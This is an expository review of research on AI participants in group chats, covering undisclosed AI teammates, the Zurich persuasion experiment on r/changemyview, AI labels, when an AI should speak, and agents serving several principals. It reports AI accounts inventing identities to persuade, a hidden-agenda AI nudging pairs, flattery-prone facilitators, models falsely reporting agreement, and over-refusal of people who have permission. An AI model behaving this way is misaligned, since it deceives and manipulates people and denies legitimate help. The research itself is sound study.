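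| Triad | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans and a supportive AI | No significant change | +0.59 |
| Two humans and a contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 |
| One human and two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | No significant change |

These figures may describe only one of the three tasks, probably the film plots. The statistical model allowed the effects to differ between tasks, and the degrees of freedom for the main results (64 and 67 for the triads with one contrarian AI) are about what one would expect from the groups in a single task.

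The main results stayed the same when Yan and colleagues accounted for how well each participant had recognised the AIs. They call this influence without awareness a "social blindspot". But the experiment cannot show whether disclosure would have changed anything, because no group knew about its AI. It also had no groups in which a human followed instructions to keep disagreeing, which might have made teammates feel just as unsafe.

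The contrarian AI also had a benefit. In the survival task, people who had worked with one improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human triads did. A companion analysis, *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025), suggests how this could happen. It covers 92 triads with 212 humans and 64 AIs in an analytical task. Participation stayed balanced, but supportive AIs led groups to combine ideas and seek consensus, while contrarian AIs led them to elaborate their arguments and negotiate disagreements. How much individuals learned depended on the quality of the reasoning, not on how much they wrote.

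Participation was balanced in the Social Blindspot experiment, whereas AI teammates in some other experiments posted more than anyone else. A timing rule may explain the difference. Each AI in the Social Blindspot experiment checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted only half the time, or roughly once every 50 seconds.

An AI dissenter might do less harm to psychological safety if people know it is an AI. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, participants knew that an AI was challenging the seniors, and its counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible. People may take an objection less personally if they know it doesn't come from a human. But that AI also posted less often and usually asked questions, so the label is only one possible reason for the difference. Researchers could test the label's effect by using the same contrarian AI in every group and labeling it in half of them.

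### Undisclosed AI on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a total of 1,783 comments.

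The researchers described their method in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI:

- The generic version received only the post.
- The personalised version also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments.
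- The community version was a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the AI wrote 16 replies. A language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the winning reply appeared on the forum after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Author of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
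| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Humans | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters therefore made little or no detectable difference. The AIs and the humans differed by much more, but this comparison is the weakest because the researchers randomised posts only between versions of the AI.

The human figure includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty, while each AI comment was the best of 16. According to the abstract, the generic AI also had a higher success rate than 98.7 per cent of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in a year, which partly answers this objection. The researchers also report that the results held when they allowed for how quickly comments appeared. But the AIs skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and it is unclear from the abstract whether the human figure excludes them too.

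A bigger problem is that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they dropped every post that someone later deleted. People who leave their posts up may be more willing to admit changing their minds. In the worst case, if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the AIs' average success rate would fall from about 15 to about 7 per cent. That is still more than twice the human rate, so the AIs were probably more persuasive than a typical commenter, though perhaps by less than the table suggests.

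Some of that persuasiveness may have come from lies. The accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release, and found that 43 per cent claimed an identity or personal experience. They also counted 46 per cent as "identity targeting", but this included mentions of groups such as "teenagers" or "American tourists", so the AI may have used the poster's own identity less often.

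Jaidka and Ahmed also report that the AIs cited outside sources and claimed personal experience far more often than humans do. Their figures for humans come from earlier studies of the forum, so differences in topic or in how comments were coded could explain part of the gap. Nobody knows how many deltas the AIs would have earned if they hadn't made up personal histories.

According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that an AI might have written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because the forum's rules discourage users from accusing each other of being fake, and Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms.

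### The dispute over the experiment

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed users on 26 April. Their post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), quotes the researchers' defence. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but argued that telling people would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm and thought the topic important enough to justify breaking the rule. The posters had also asked for arguments against their views. The best argument for the experiment is that propagandists can do the same thing without telling anyone, and that people can prepare better if they know how well it works.

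The moderators replied that people come to the forum to talk to humans and had not agreed to take part in research. They would have refused permission, and they pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum instead. A copy cannot show whether a real poster would change their mind, so it does not fully replace a field experiment. The moderators also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments that the ethics commission had approved to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

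The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the model's instructions for profiling users falsely stated that these users had given informed consent. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands.

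The ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and announced stricter reviews, but said the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The researchers then decided not to publish and apologised. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, and that the researchers themselves were therefore responsible.

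The Social Blindspot experiment also hid AIs from its participants, but these people had agreed to join a study, were paid and learned the truth at the end, and none complained. Temporary concealment in a study that people have agreed to join therefore seems much easier to defend. On r/changemyview, even users who never received an AI comment may have been left worse off. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether users would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

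### What a label changes

Two large experiments isolated the effect of an AI label by changing only the label. Comparing a labelled AI in one study with an unlabelled AI in another cannot do this, because the AIs usually behave differently too.

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, had groups of four or five people discuss the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. Three times, a bot brought up an argument that nobody had mentioned. In the second of two studies, with 2,611 people, some groups saw the bot's name as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)", and others saw it as "Alex (AI Participant)" or "Alex (AI Moderator)".

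| Name shown | Average number of different arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 16.4 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 16.6 |

Labelling the moderator as an AI made no significant difference to how many arguments individual participants raised. But the results are consistent both with the label having no effect and with it removing most of the moderator's effect. Many people may also have guessed that the unlabelled moderator, Alex, was a bot, since its messages always began with "Have you considered". If so, the label would have given participants little new information.

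The second experiment, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), found a clear penalty for being labelled an AI. It studied 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, the players had two minutes to divide 12 points, which were worth money, and any two of them could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but their opponents' screens labelled some of them "AI". Players did not know how they themselves were labelled.

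In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18 per cent less per round. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind initially offered the "AI" 2.4 points and the "Human" 3.3. The "AI" players were included in slightly fewer deals (83.5 against 88.2 per cent of rounds), but most of the earnings gap came from receiving less when they were included. They received less even in deals that all three players accepted.

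In half of the experiment, players were told that each AI was acting on behalf of a human. The penalty was about the same in both halves, although the experiment could not quite rule out a small difference. People who send an AI to negotiate for them could therefore lose money simply because it is labeled as an AI. But splitting points is very different from having a conversation, so this penalty does not show that people would ignore an AI's ideas in a discussion.

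Mistaking a human for an AI may also do harm. Participants in the Social Blindspot experiment took more than a quarter of their human teammates for AIs. If people treat suspected AIs as they treat labelled ones, the presence of hidden AIs could harm humans who write like them. In the tangram game, people were less willing to adopt descriptions from partners they suspected of being AIs, though they may have disliked the descriptions themselves. Reliable labels could protect humans from suspicion, but only if people trust that unlabelled participants are human.

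Discounting a contribution because it came from an AI is a mistake if its value doesn't depend on the source. If an AI argues that hospitals should use software because it does not get tired, group members can judge the argument without knowing who made it. But if a commenter claims to have counselled trauma victims, the value of the comment depends on whether that is true. Labelling the comments on r/changemyview as AI-written would have made many of them worthless as testimony but left their other arguments intact.

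A label also lets people decline to talk with an AI. For *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025), researchers ran a YouTube account that openly described itself as an AI and challenged videos about dieting and masculinity. One user replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further. The researchers lost a chance to persuade that user, but the user could decide whether to talk with an AI. The employee who moved talk about hiring away from Team Agent made a similar choice.

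Labels do less to protect people who stay in the conversation. Participants in Song and colleagues' study felt pressure from agents they knew were AIs. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people each talked to a flattering chatbot. Some saw a permanent banner saying that it was an AI, and others saw one warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The labels changed how people perceived the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

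### Rules on disclosure

Rules from the forum, Reddit and OpenAI applied to the experiment on r/changemyview, but none of them prevented it. The forum bans undisclosed AI, and one of its moderators argued that the invented identities also broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Jaidka and Ahmed note that the January 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies requires disclosure when people are interacting with an automated system. The accounts used GPT-4o anyway, along with models from Anthropic and Meta.

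Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make informed decisions. Because this rule concerns manipulation rather than disclosure, a labelled AI could still break it, and an undisclosed AI that made only honest arguments might not.

Enforcement is difficult because moderators and users mostly see only text, and people are bad at telling whether an AI wrote it. Platforms can detect AI participants more easily because they can analyse many messages at once. After the experiment, Reddit improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But such systems can also discourage people from disclosing that an account is a bot. YouTube removed many of the openly artificial account's first comments,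 and the account's creators thought this was because of either the links in the comments or the disclosure that a bot had written them.

### Labels in a long conversation

A notice when an AI joins is probably enough for a ten-minute chat with a fixed group. In a conversation that lasts for months, people who join later don't see the notice, and members forward messages without it. A label next to the AI's name on every message solves most of this problem, if the label stays attached when someone quotes or forwards the message.

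People who know that a participant is an AI can still get used to it and treat it as a member of the group. For *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), one researcher added a personal AI agent called Liv to nine group chats with friends, who knew what Liv was. One friend called it "still a bot" but agreed that it was "one of us", and predicted that the group would certainly notice if it disappeared. The participants were the researcher's friends and were talking about the researcher's own project, so their warmth may be unusual.

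That need not be a problem. The friends were not mistaken about anything, and a weekly reminder would have told them nothing new. It becomes a problem if familiarity leads people to assume that what is true of human friends is also true of the AI, for example that Liv will not repeat what they say in its owner's other chats. People cannot tell from a label that reads only "AI" whether the AI will do this, or whether it has looked through members' old posts before replying.

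Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure alone is not enough and that independent auditors should examine how AI systems present themselves as credible. They are right that labeling an AI cannot make it honest, although a label would have immediately exposed the worst lies on r/changemyview. In long conversations, a practical addition would be to let any member ask the AI at any time who runs it, what it can read and what it remembers, and to show everyone the answer. The operator would have to supply these answers, because a language model's own answers would be unreliable.

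## When should an AI speak, and when should it stay silent?

Current language models can usually tell that a fact is relevant to a group's conversation, but they often post it too early. In most everyday chats, an AI participant should therefore wait until someone calls on it. But a group that is about to make a serious mistake may need the AI to speak up without being asked, and some conversations go better without any AI.

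### Why silence is hard for a chatbot

Chatbots mostly learn from conversations with one person, in which every message calls for an answer. In a group, the AI has to judge whether someone is addressing it, whether it has anything to add, and whether a human is about to say the same thing. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) points out that a text message is complete when it appears. The AI can't listen for the end of a turn, as it could in speech, so it has to decide at every moment whether to post.

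Recognising whose turn it is to speak is the easiest of these tasks. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict who would write next from the last five messages in real group chats. GPT-4o was right 70 per cent of the time when the latest message addressed a particular person. But 95 per cent of the messages were open to anyone, and for those it was right 12 per cent of the time, no better than chance. An older model, trained further on these chats and allowed to answer "anyone", recognised 85 per cent of the open messages. A model can therefore learn to recognise when anyone may speak next, but not to predict who will.

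Liu and colleagues had 24 people chat in groups of three, then go through the chats message by message and explain why they had written something or held back. Participants mentioned relevance most often, but they also stayed silent because they expected someone else to make the point, because others were busy writing, or because they had already said a lot. A chatbot that checks only whether its answer is relevant ignores these other reasons.

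### "Inner Thoughts" in a five-message chat

Liu and colleagues turned these reasons into a method called Inner Thoughts. A language model writes short private notes, called thoughts, throughout the conversation and posts one only if it scores high enough. Each cycle has five steps:

1. **Trigger.** A new message, or ten seconds without one, starts the cycle.
2. **Retrieval.** The system looks for stored facts and earlier thoughts that fit the latest message. It keeps those with a saliency above 0.3, where saliency = similarity × weight × 0.95ⁿ. Similarity is the cosine between the stored text and either the message or the model's one-sentence interpretation of it, whichever is higher. The weight is the item's importance, and n is the number of steps since the system last used it.
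3. **Thought formation.** The model writes some quick reactions and some more considered thoughts, each shorter than 15 words.
4. **Evaluation.** The model gives its two best reasons for posting a thought and its two best reasons against, then rates the thought from 1 to 5. The system averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each of them, and multiplies the result by 1.02ᵐ, where m is the number of steps since the AI last posted.
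5. **Participation.** If anyone may speak, the AI posts its best thought if the score reaches a threshold. If the message addresses the AI, it posts its best thought anyway. If the message addresses someone else, the AI interrupts only above a separate threshold.

Suppose Mia, Leo, Priya and Sam are planning a weekend trip, and the AI has stored the fact that no trains run to the coast on Friday evening. The threshold is 4 for speaking and 4.5 for interrupting. The ratings below are invented.

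| Message | Who may speak next | The AI's best thought | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mia asks everyone where to go | Anyone | Ask what they enjoy | 2.4 × 1.02 = 2.4 | Silent |
| 2. Leo suggests taking the Friday evening train to the coast | Anyone | No trains run then | 3.6 × 1.04 = 3.7 | Silent |
| 3. Mia asks Priya if that suits her | Priya | No trains run then | 3.8 × 1.06 = 4.0 | Silent |
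| 4. Priya agrees, if the hotel is cheap | Anyone | Offer to compare hotels | 3.0 × 1.08 = 3.2 | Silent |
| 5. Sam is about to buy the train tickets | Anyone | No trains run then | 4.5 × 1.10 = 5.0 | Posts |

After Leo's message, the stored fact might have a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 1. Its saliency is 0.6 × 0.95² = 0.54, so the system retrieves it. The model gives a 50 per cent probability to a rating of 3, 40 per cent to 4 and 10 per cent to 5, for an average of 3.6. The fact is relevant, but the friends have not chosen a destination yet, and Leo may check the timetable himself. After the third message, the score would be high enough for the AI to speak if the turn were open to anyone, but Mia has asked Priya. When Sam is about to pay, waiting would do more harm than it would have earlier.

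It is debatable whether the AI should have waited that long. By the fifth message, all four friends have been discussing a plan that does not work, and correcting Leo earlier would have saved them time. The method lets people adjust this trade-off, but someone still has to choose the thresholds.

The factor for silence is also questionable. Liu and colleagues assume that the longer people stay quiet, the more they feel a need to contribute. With a threshold of 4, a thought that the model rates at a neutral 3 becomes good enough to say after 15 steps of silence, even if it is no more useful than before. That may suit a sociable chatbot, but a work assistant doesn't need to remind people that it is there.

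In tests, people preferred Inner Thoughts more than 82 per cent of the time to a system that predicted the next speaker. That system was a weak competitor, because such predictions are no better than chance for most messages. The comparison cannot show whether people would prefer Inner Thoughts to an AI that waits until someone calls on it.

### Current scores

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested timing separately from content. In groups of two to four, 89 people held 35 typed conversations about research questions or plans for a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as one about trains from Boston to New York. Group members then marked the best place in the conversation for each message and the range of acceptable places.

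The resulting benchmark, PITCH, gives a model one of these messages and reveals the conversation turn by turn. After each turn, the model decides whether to post the message, and its first "yes" is final. The researchers tested 15 models in 28 configurations, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Chose a place that a participant considered best | Chose a place that a participant considered acceptable |
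|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When choosing in real time when to post, the models posted 46 per cent of the messages earlier than any participant would have accepted, and only 1 per cent later. They could identify a good moment when given what came next in the conversation, but they did not predict that a better moment was coming.

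In this test, a model can be right on almost every turn and still interrupt in nearly half of all conversations. Suppose the right moment to speak comes after 20 turns, and the model wrongly outputs "yes" on 3 per cent of the turns before it. The chance that it posts too early is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46 per cent.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people do better than models, but the evidence for this is weak. The paper reports 192 human placements in one passage and 331 in another. Even with 331, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the people's score of 23.7 per cent runs from 19 to 28 per cent. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 32.8 per cent. A perfect score is also unrealistic, because two participants chose the same best place only 41 per cent of the time.

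In 93 per cent of their explanations for posting, the models' only reason was that the message was relevant, and in about one in 700 they considered waiting. The second figure probably understates how often models consider waiting, because the analysis covered only decisions to post, and a model that considered waiting would more often have stayed silent.

PITCH mainly tests when to speak rather than whether to, since participants rejected a message entirely in only 4 per cent of their judgments. *When2Speak* (2026) tests whether to speak, and its results show the opposite mistake of staying silent too often. They show that training can make a model quieter without giving it good timing. Four open models trained on its conversations missed 74 to 79 per cent of the turns where they should have spoken, but spoke at fewer than 1 per cent of the turns where they should have stayed silent. Judging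 from the scores, speaking was right at only about one turn in eight, so a model that never spoke would have been right almost 90 per cent of the time.

Simple rules may help in the meantime. In the experiment by Liu, Kuo and colleagues, a language model wrote facilitation rules for itself. One was to wait 60 to 90 seconds after a difficult ethical question, so that people have time to think. If the group is making a structural error, however, the AI should correct it immediately.

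### At the table, outside or in another room

Designers can also leave the timing to the humans. In the experiment with the talking AI Lisa, Johnson and colleagues gave 18 pairs different amounts of control over when it could speak. The participants did not know that Lisa had instructions to nudge them towards a particular option.

| Where Lisa was | Influence on the discussion | Talk between the two people |
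|---|---|---|
| At the table | Contributed many new ideas and argued for its option | They watched each other's reactions and challenged Lisa together |
| Outside until invited | Mostly built on the pair's own ideas, but also argued for its option | They often planned and chatted alone first |
| In private rooms | Contributed many new ideas, and its nudges went unnoticed | They reported back selectively and competed more |

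Participants' politeness increased the influence of Lisa, the AI in the conversation. They rarely ignored it completely, partly because they worried about how their partner would judge them. They invited it to speak when the conversation paused and asked it to confirm things they already agreed on. Each request gave Lisa another chance to promote its option.

Being able to keep Lisa outside helped less than one might expect, because most pairs invited it in as soon as it raised its virtual hand, often out of curiosity, and then let it stay for the rest of the discussion. Removing it could require an explanation, as when one participant asked, "Why'd you kick her out?"

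In the private rooms, Lisa's influence was harder to notice because it came with praise. When one participant asked whether cooking could bring students together, Lisa praised the idea and added that students could trace where the ingredients came from. The addition served Lisa's hidden goal of presenting humanity as one interconnected group.

Participants' ratings of how much Lisa had influenced their decisions did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. But people cannot report influence they have not noticed, and 18 pairs are too few to detect small differences. Participants with strong assigned preferences said they watched for errors more when Lisa waited outside than when it was in private rooms (p < 0.001). They also reported leaving less of the work to others when Lisa was at the table. The paper gives p = 0.046 for this second result, but its test value (χ² = 5.76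 with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to p = 0.056, which is weaker evidence.

Having Lisa wait outside was the most popular of the three arrangements. One participant liked being able to "let the humans do the humaning" before bringing Lisa in.

### Prompting quiet members

An AI facilitator that tries to get a quiet member to speak also has to choose who sees its message. Two experiments with scripted bots, conducted before current language models existed, suggest that this choice matters.

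In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2022), 42 groups of three to six strangers wrote an advertising slogan. Every six minutes, a bot identified the member who had contributed least.

| What the bot did | Inequality of contributions (Gini coefficient) |
|---|---|
| Named the quiet member publicly | 0.19 |
| Named the quiet member in a private message | 0.11 |
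| Publicly asked everyone to contribute | 0.10 |
| Made a general remark about balanced participation | 0.15 |

People found private messages less embarrassing than public ones. Some said a public prompt could make a quiet person withdraw after a brief reply. Do and colleagues recommend naming the quiet person in a private message, but publicly asking everyone balanced participation about as well. Only seven groups used each version, so one or two unusual groups could have changed the ranking. None of the approaches produced better slogans.

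In another version, the bot privately asked the most active member to involve the quiet one. This did not balance participation significantly better than publicly naming the quiet member, but people found it less embarrassing and intrusive. They also said they were slightly more willing to involve quiet members than before, while people whose bot had named quiet members publicly said they were less willing. The evidence for this difference is borderline, but it fits the concern that people help each other less when an AI does it for them.

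The bot can also be wrong about who is quiet. In *To Err is AI* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2023), 175 people wrote an advertising post in small groups. In some groups, the bot privately told every member they had contributed too little. In others, it told everyone they were contributing enough, even though one member, secretly a computer program, had posted only two short messages.

People accepted the bot much less when it wrongly criticised them (2.7 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale), but they contributed more. In some groups, the bot also let members correct it by asking them to rate their own contributions, and apologised if they disagreed with its assessment. Wrongly criticised people in these groups rated the discussion about as highly as those the bot had reassured, but their acceptance of the bot was hardly higher (2.8).

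Do and colleagues suggest that designers who want people to accept a bot should let it miss some quiet members rather than have it criticise active ones. But the bot that missed the quiet member reassured everyone instead of staying silent, and people may have liked the praise. A facilitator tuned for higher ratings could therefore learn to flatter the group while ignoring the person left out.

### When a capable AI seems like a boss

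People can dislike an interruption even if its content is good. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, showed 50 people four videos of a team meeting with a talking device called TAI. In each video, TAI made either good or poor suggestions, and either waited for a question or repeatedly intervened. Half the participants imagined being the team lead, and the other half a team member. Everyone rated how much TAI seemed like a superior and how much it seemed like a teammate, on scales from 1 to 7.

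| TAI's behaviour | Superior (leads / members) | Teammate (leads / members) |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions, often intervened | 5.2 / 4.5 | 3.0 / 2.9 |
| Good suggestions, only when asked | 2.3 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 4.4 |
| Poor suggestions, often intervened | 2.1 / 1.5 | 3.2 / 2.9 |
| Poor suggestions, only when asked | 1.6 / 1.8 | 4.3 / 3.5 |

TAI seemed like a boss because it was competent and also took initiative. The team lead could correct its poor suggestions and still appear to be in charge, but when its suggestions were good, some participants thought the lead had become unnecessary. As AI systems become more capable, interruptions that once seemed merely annoying may therefore start to threaten people's positions.

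People were reacting to scripted videos in which TAI spoke only to the team lead. The proactive version intervened constantly, so Ghosh and colleagues did not test how people would react to a capable AI that spoke up once, at the right moment.

### Choosing a rule for each setting

An AI that speaks only when called leaves the timing to people who know their group. It does not compete with the leader for attention, and the bystander effect seen with Team Agent is less likely. The main drawback is that people ask for help only if they know they need it. Sam would not ask about trains that he believes are running, and a junior member may not dare to question a plan by calling on the AI in front of senior colleagues. This rule suits chats among friends, where most mistakes do little harm, and meetings with a human leader.

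The best argument for letting an AI intervene is that groups often do not know what information they are missing. In the professorship experiment, groups chose the right candidate much more often when GPT-5 joined in selectively. In *GCAgent* (2026), AI agents spent 350 days in real group chats, and the number of messages rose by 28.8 per cent. More messages do not necessarily make a better conversation, but an AI that speaks in a dormant group is unlikely to interrupt much.

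The evidence supports intervention mainly in structured decisions where members know different facts and expect an AI facilitator. Intervening also makes sense to correct urgent errors such as Sam's. Developers should choose specific triggers, because current models are bad at judging more generally when they could help. In the conversations behind PITCH, participants agreed more about when to intervene if there was a clear cue, such as a direct question about a bus fare.

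Neither rule helps people who do not want an AI to read their conversation, because a silent AI may still have access to everything they write. Some people who worked with Team Agent moved sensitive discussions to places it could not read. People may also need time to develop their own ideas. When pairs began without Lisa, they often came up with ideas themselves, and Lisa then mostly built on those.

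Keeping AI out has drawbacks too. The group may miss a useful fact, and members may consult chatbots privately, which made the pairs in Lisa's experiment more competitive. A human-only discussion therefore works best if everyone agrees not to consult an AI on the side. It is also easier to exclude an AI in advance than to remove one in front of everyone. A team could reserve the first ten minutes of a meeting for humans, or keep AI agents out of the channel where it discusses hiring.

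The case for human-only spaces is strongest for sensitive personal matters, the early stages of brainstorming, and communities such as r/changemyview, where people come to talk to other humans. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and observation. Researchers could test it more rigorously by randomly giving some teams a channel without AI and measuring whether their members raise problems more often than members of other teams.

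## Whom should an AI serve when the members of a group disagree?

An instruction to follow "the user" is unclear in a group chat, because every member is a user and they may want different things. Suppose Nora and Petra share a chat with an AI that can book trips. Nora asks for a hotel on the coast, and Petra then asks for one in a city. If the AI follows each new request, it books the city hotel but switches to the coast if Nora asks again, so the trip depends on who types last.

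A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an AI system is meant to follow. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train language models almost entirely for one principal at a time. The usual chat format has a single place for "the user", so software puts everyone's messages there with their names attached. Training also typically reduces people's preferences to one score per answer. A model doesn't learn from either of these what to do when an answer is good for one member of the group and bad for another.

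### Three rules, three trips

Suppose each friend rates three destinations from 0 to 10.

| | Coast | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Omar | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Petra | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | **19** | 15 |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 3 | **5** |
| First choices | **2** | 1 | 0 |

The city has the largest total, the mountains are best for the worst-off member, and the coast wins a majority vote. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would also choose the coast.

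All three rules are reasonable. Adding up the ratings accounts for how strongly people feel, so Petra's enthusiasm for the city can outweigh the others' milder preference for the coast. Going by the lowest rating protects people from a trip they would hate, but it would pick the mountains even if everyone else loved the city. A vote requires no numbers, but it lets two people with a slight preference overrule a third who cares a lot.

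Ratings are also hard to compare between people, since nobody can check whether Petra's 10 means more than Nora's 7. One way to make them comparable is to stretch each person's ratings so that their favourite gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0. The coast then has the largest total, with 20 points against 15 for the city, and every destination has a lowest rating of 0. The first rule now gives a different answer and the second gives none, although nobody has changed their mind. Members can also change the result by exaggerating. If Omar raised the coast to 10 and lowered the city to 0 in the original table, the coast would win by 17 points to 16.

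Yang and colleagues describe the AI's task with a formula. Among the actions that the group's rules allow, the AI should choose the action a with the largest value of

w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + w_N U_N(a),

where Uᵢ(a) is how good the action is for member i and wᵢ is how much that member counts. With equal weights, the AI books the city. If Omar counts two and a half times as much as the others, it books the coast. The formula doesn't say where the weights come from, so it leaves the hardest part of the problem to someone else. It also cannot express every view of fairness. No set of weights makes the mountains the outright winner, so friends who care most about the worst-off person would need a different formula.

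### What developers' rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then the user's. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. That works well for one person, who may simply have changed her mind, but in a group the rule doesn't distinguish between a member changing her mind and another member overruling her.

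OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged, so a group chat probably still poses the same problem. The new version also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In a group, this is a reason for an AI not to work out a compromise by itself and book it.

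*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, separates principals from third parties, whose interests Claude should consider but whose instructions it need not follow. The principals are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing it. Petra's position in the chat therefore depends on her role. If she is a user, she can tell Claude to stop the booking. If Claude is acting only for Nora, Petra is a third party, and Claude should consider her interests but need not stop the booking when she asks.

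The constitution covers conversations with several users. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritise them, and can give one user authority over a project's design and another authority over its resources. This suits a company where people have defined jobs. Neither the constitution nor the ranking of instructions in OpenAI's 2025 Spec has a rule for combining the wishes of three friends with equal standing.

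Rules on even-handedness don't fill this gap, because an AI that describes the coast and the city fairly may still have to book one of them. The constitution compares Claude to a mediator or civil servant who serves people across political and moral divides, and the 2025 Spec asks for an objective point of view by default.

The rules on manipulation are more useful. OpenAI wants its models to avoid steering users to pursue an agenda. Under the constitution, Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should treat any influence it would not want to disclose as a warning sign. But an AI can steer a group without telling any member anything misleading, for example by repeating Nora's proposal more often than Petra's. In the charity experiments by Parisi and colleagues, facilitators seem to have shifted money between charities in this way,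 though no one had told them to.

### How well models handle several principals

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three tasks with simulated users. In the first, users with different levels of authority gave instructions that sometimes conflicted. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to work on a new model while an engineer asked to continue. The correct answer was to follow the person with more authority and keep to the company's overall goal.

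Conflict made nearly all the models worse at following the instructions they should have. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86 to 62 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 94 to 87 per cent. The stronger models lost less accuracy, but the task was easier than the friends' problem because the researchers had already decided who mattered most, so the models had to obey a hierarchy rather than find a fair compromise.

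The second task was to guard information, such as a salary database, that only some people were allowed to see. Others tried to get it, sometimes by pretending to have permission.

| Model | Protecting restricted information (out of 100) | Helping people with permission (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept secrets partly by refusing people who had a right to the information. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did well on both measures. Protection also weakened over time. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth, so a short test can make a model look more discreet than it would be in a group chat that lasts for months.

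The third task was to find a meeting time for several people, which required asking each of them when they were free. Even the best model failed in a fifth of the conversations. Some models announced that everyone had agreed even though one participant had said they could not come.

### One AI for everyone or one for each member

Another answer to conflicting wishes is to give each member their own AI. Nora's could argue for the coast and Petra's for the city, and neither would have divided loyalties. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared this arrangement with a single AI that served everyone. They used 77 simulated scenarios in four settings:

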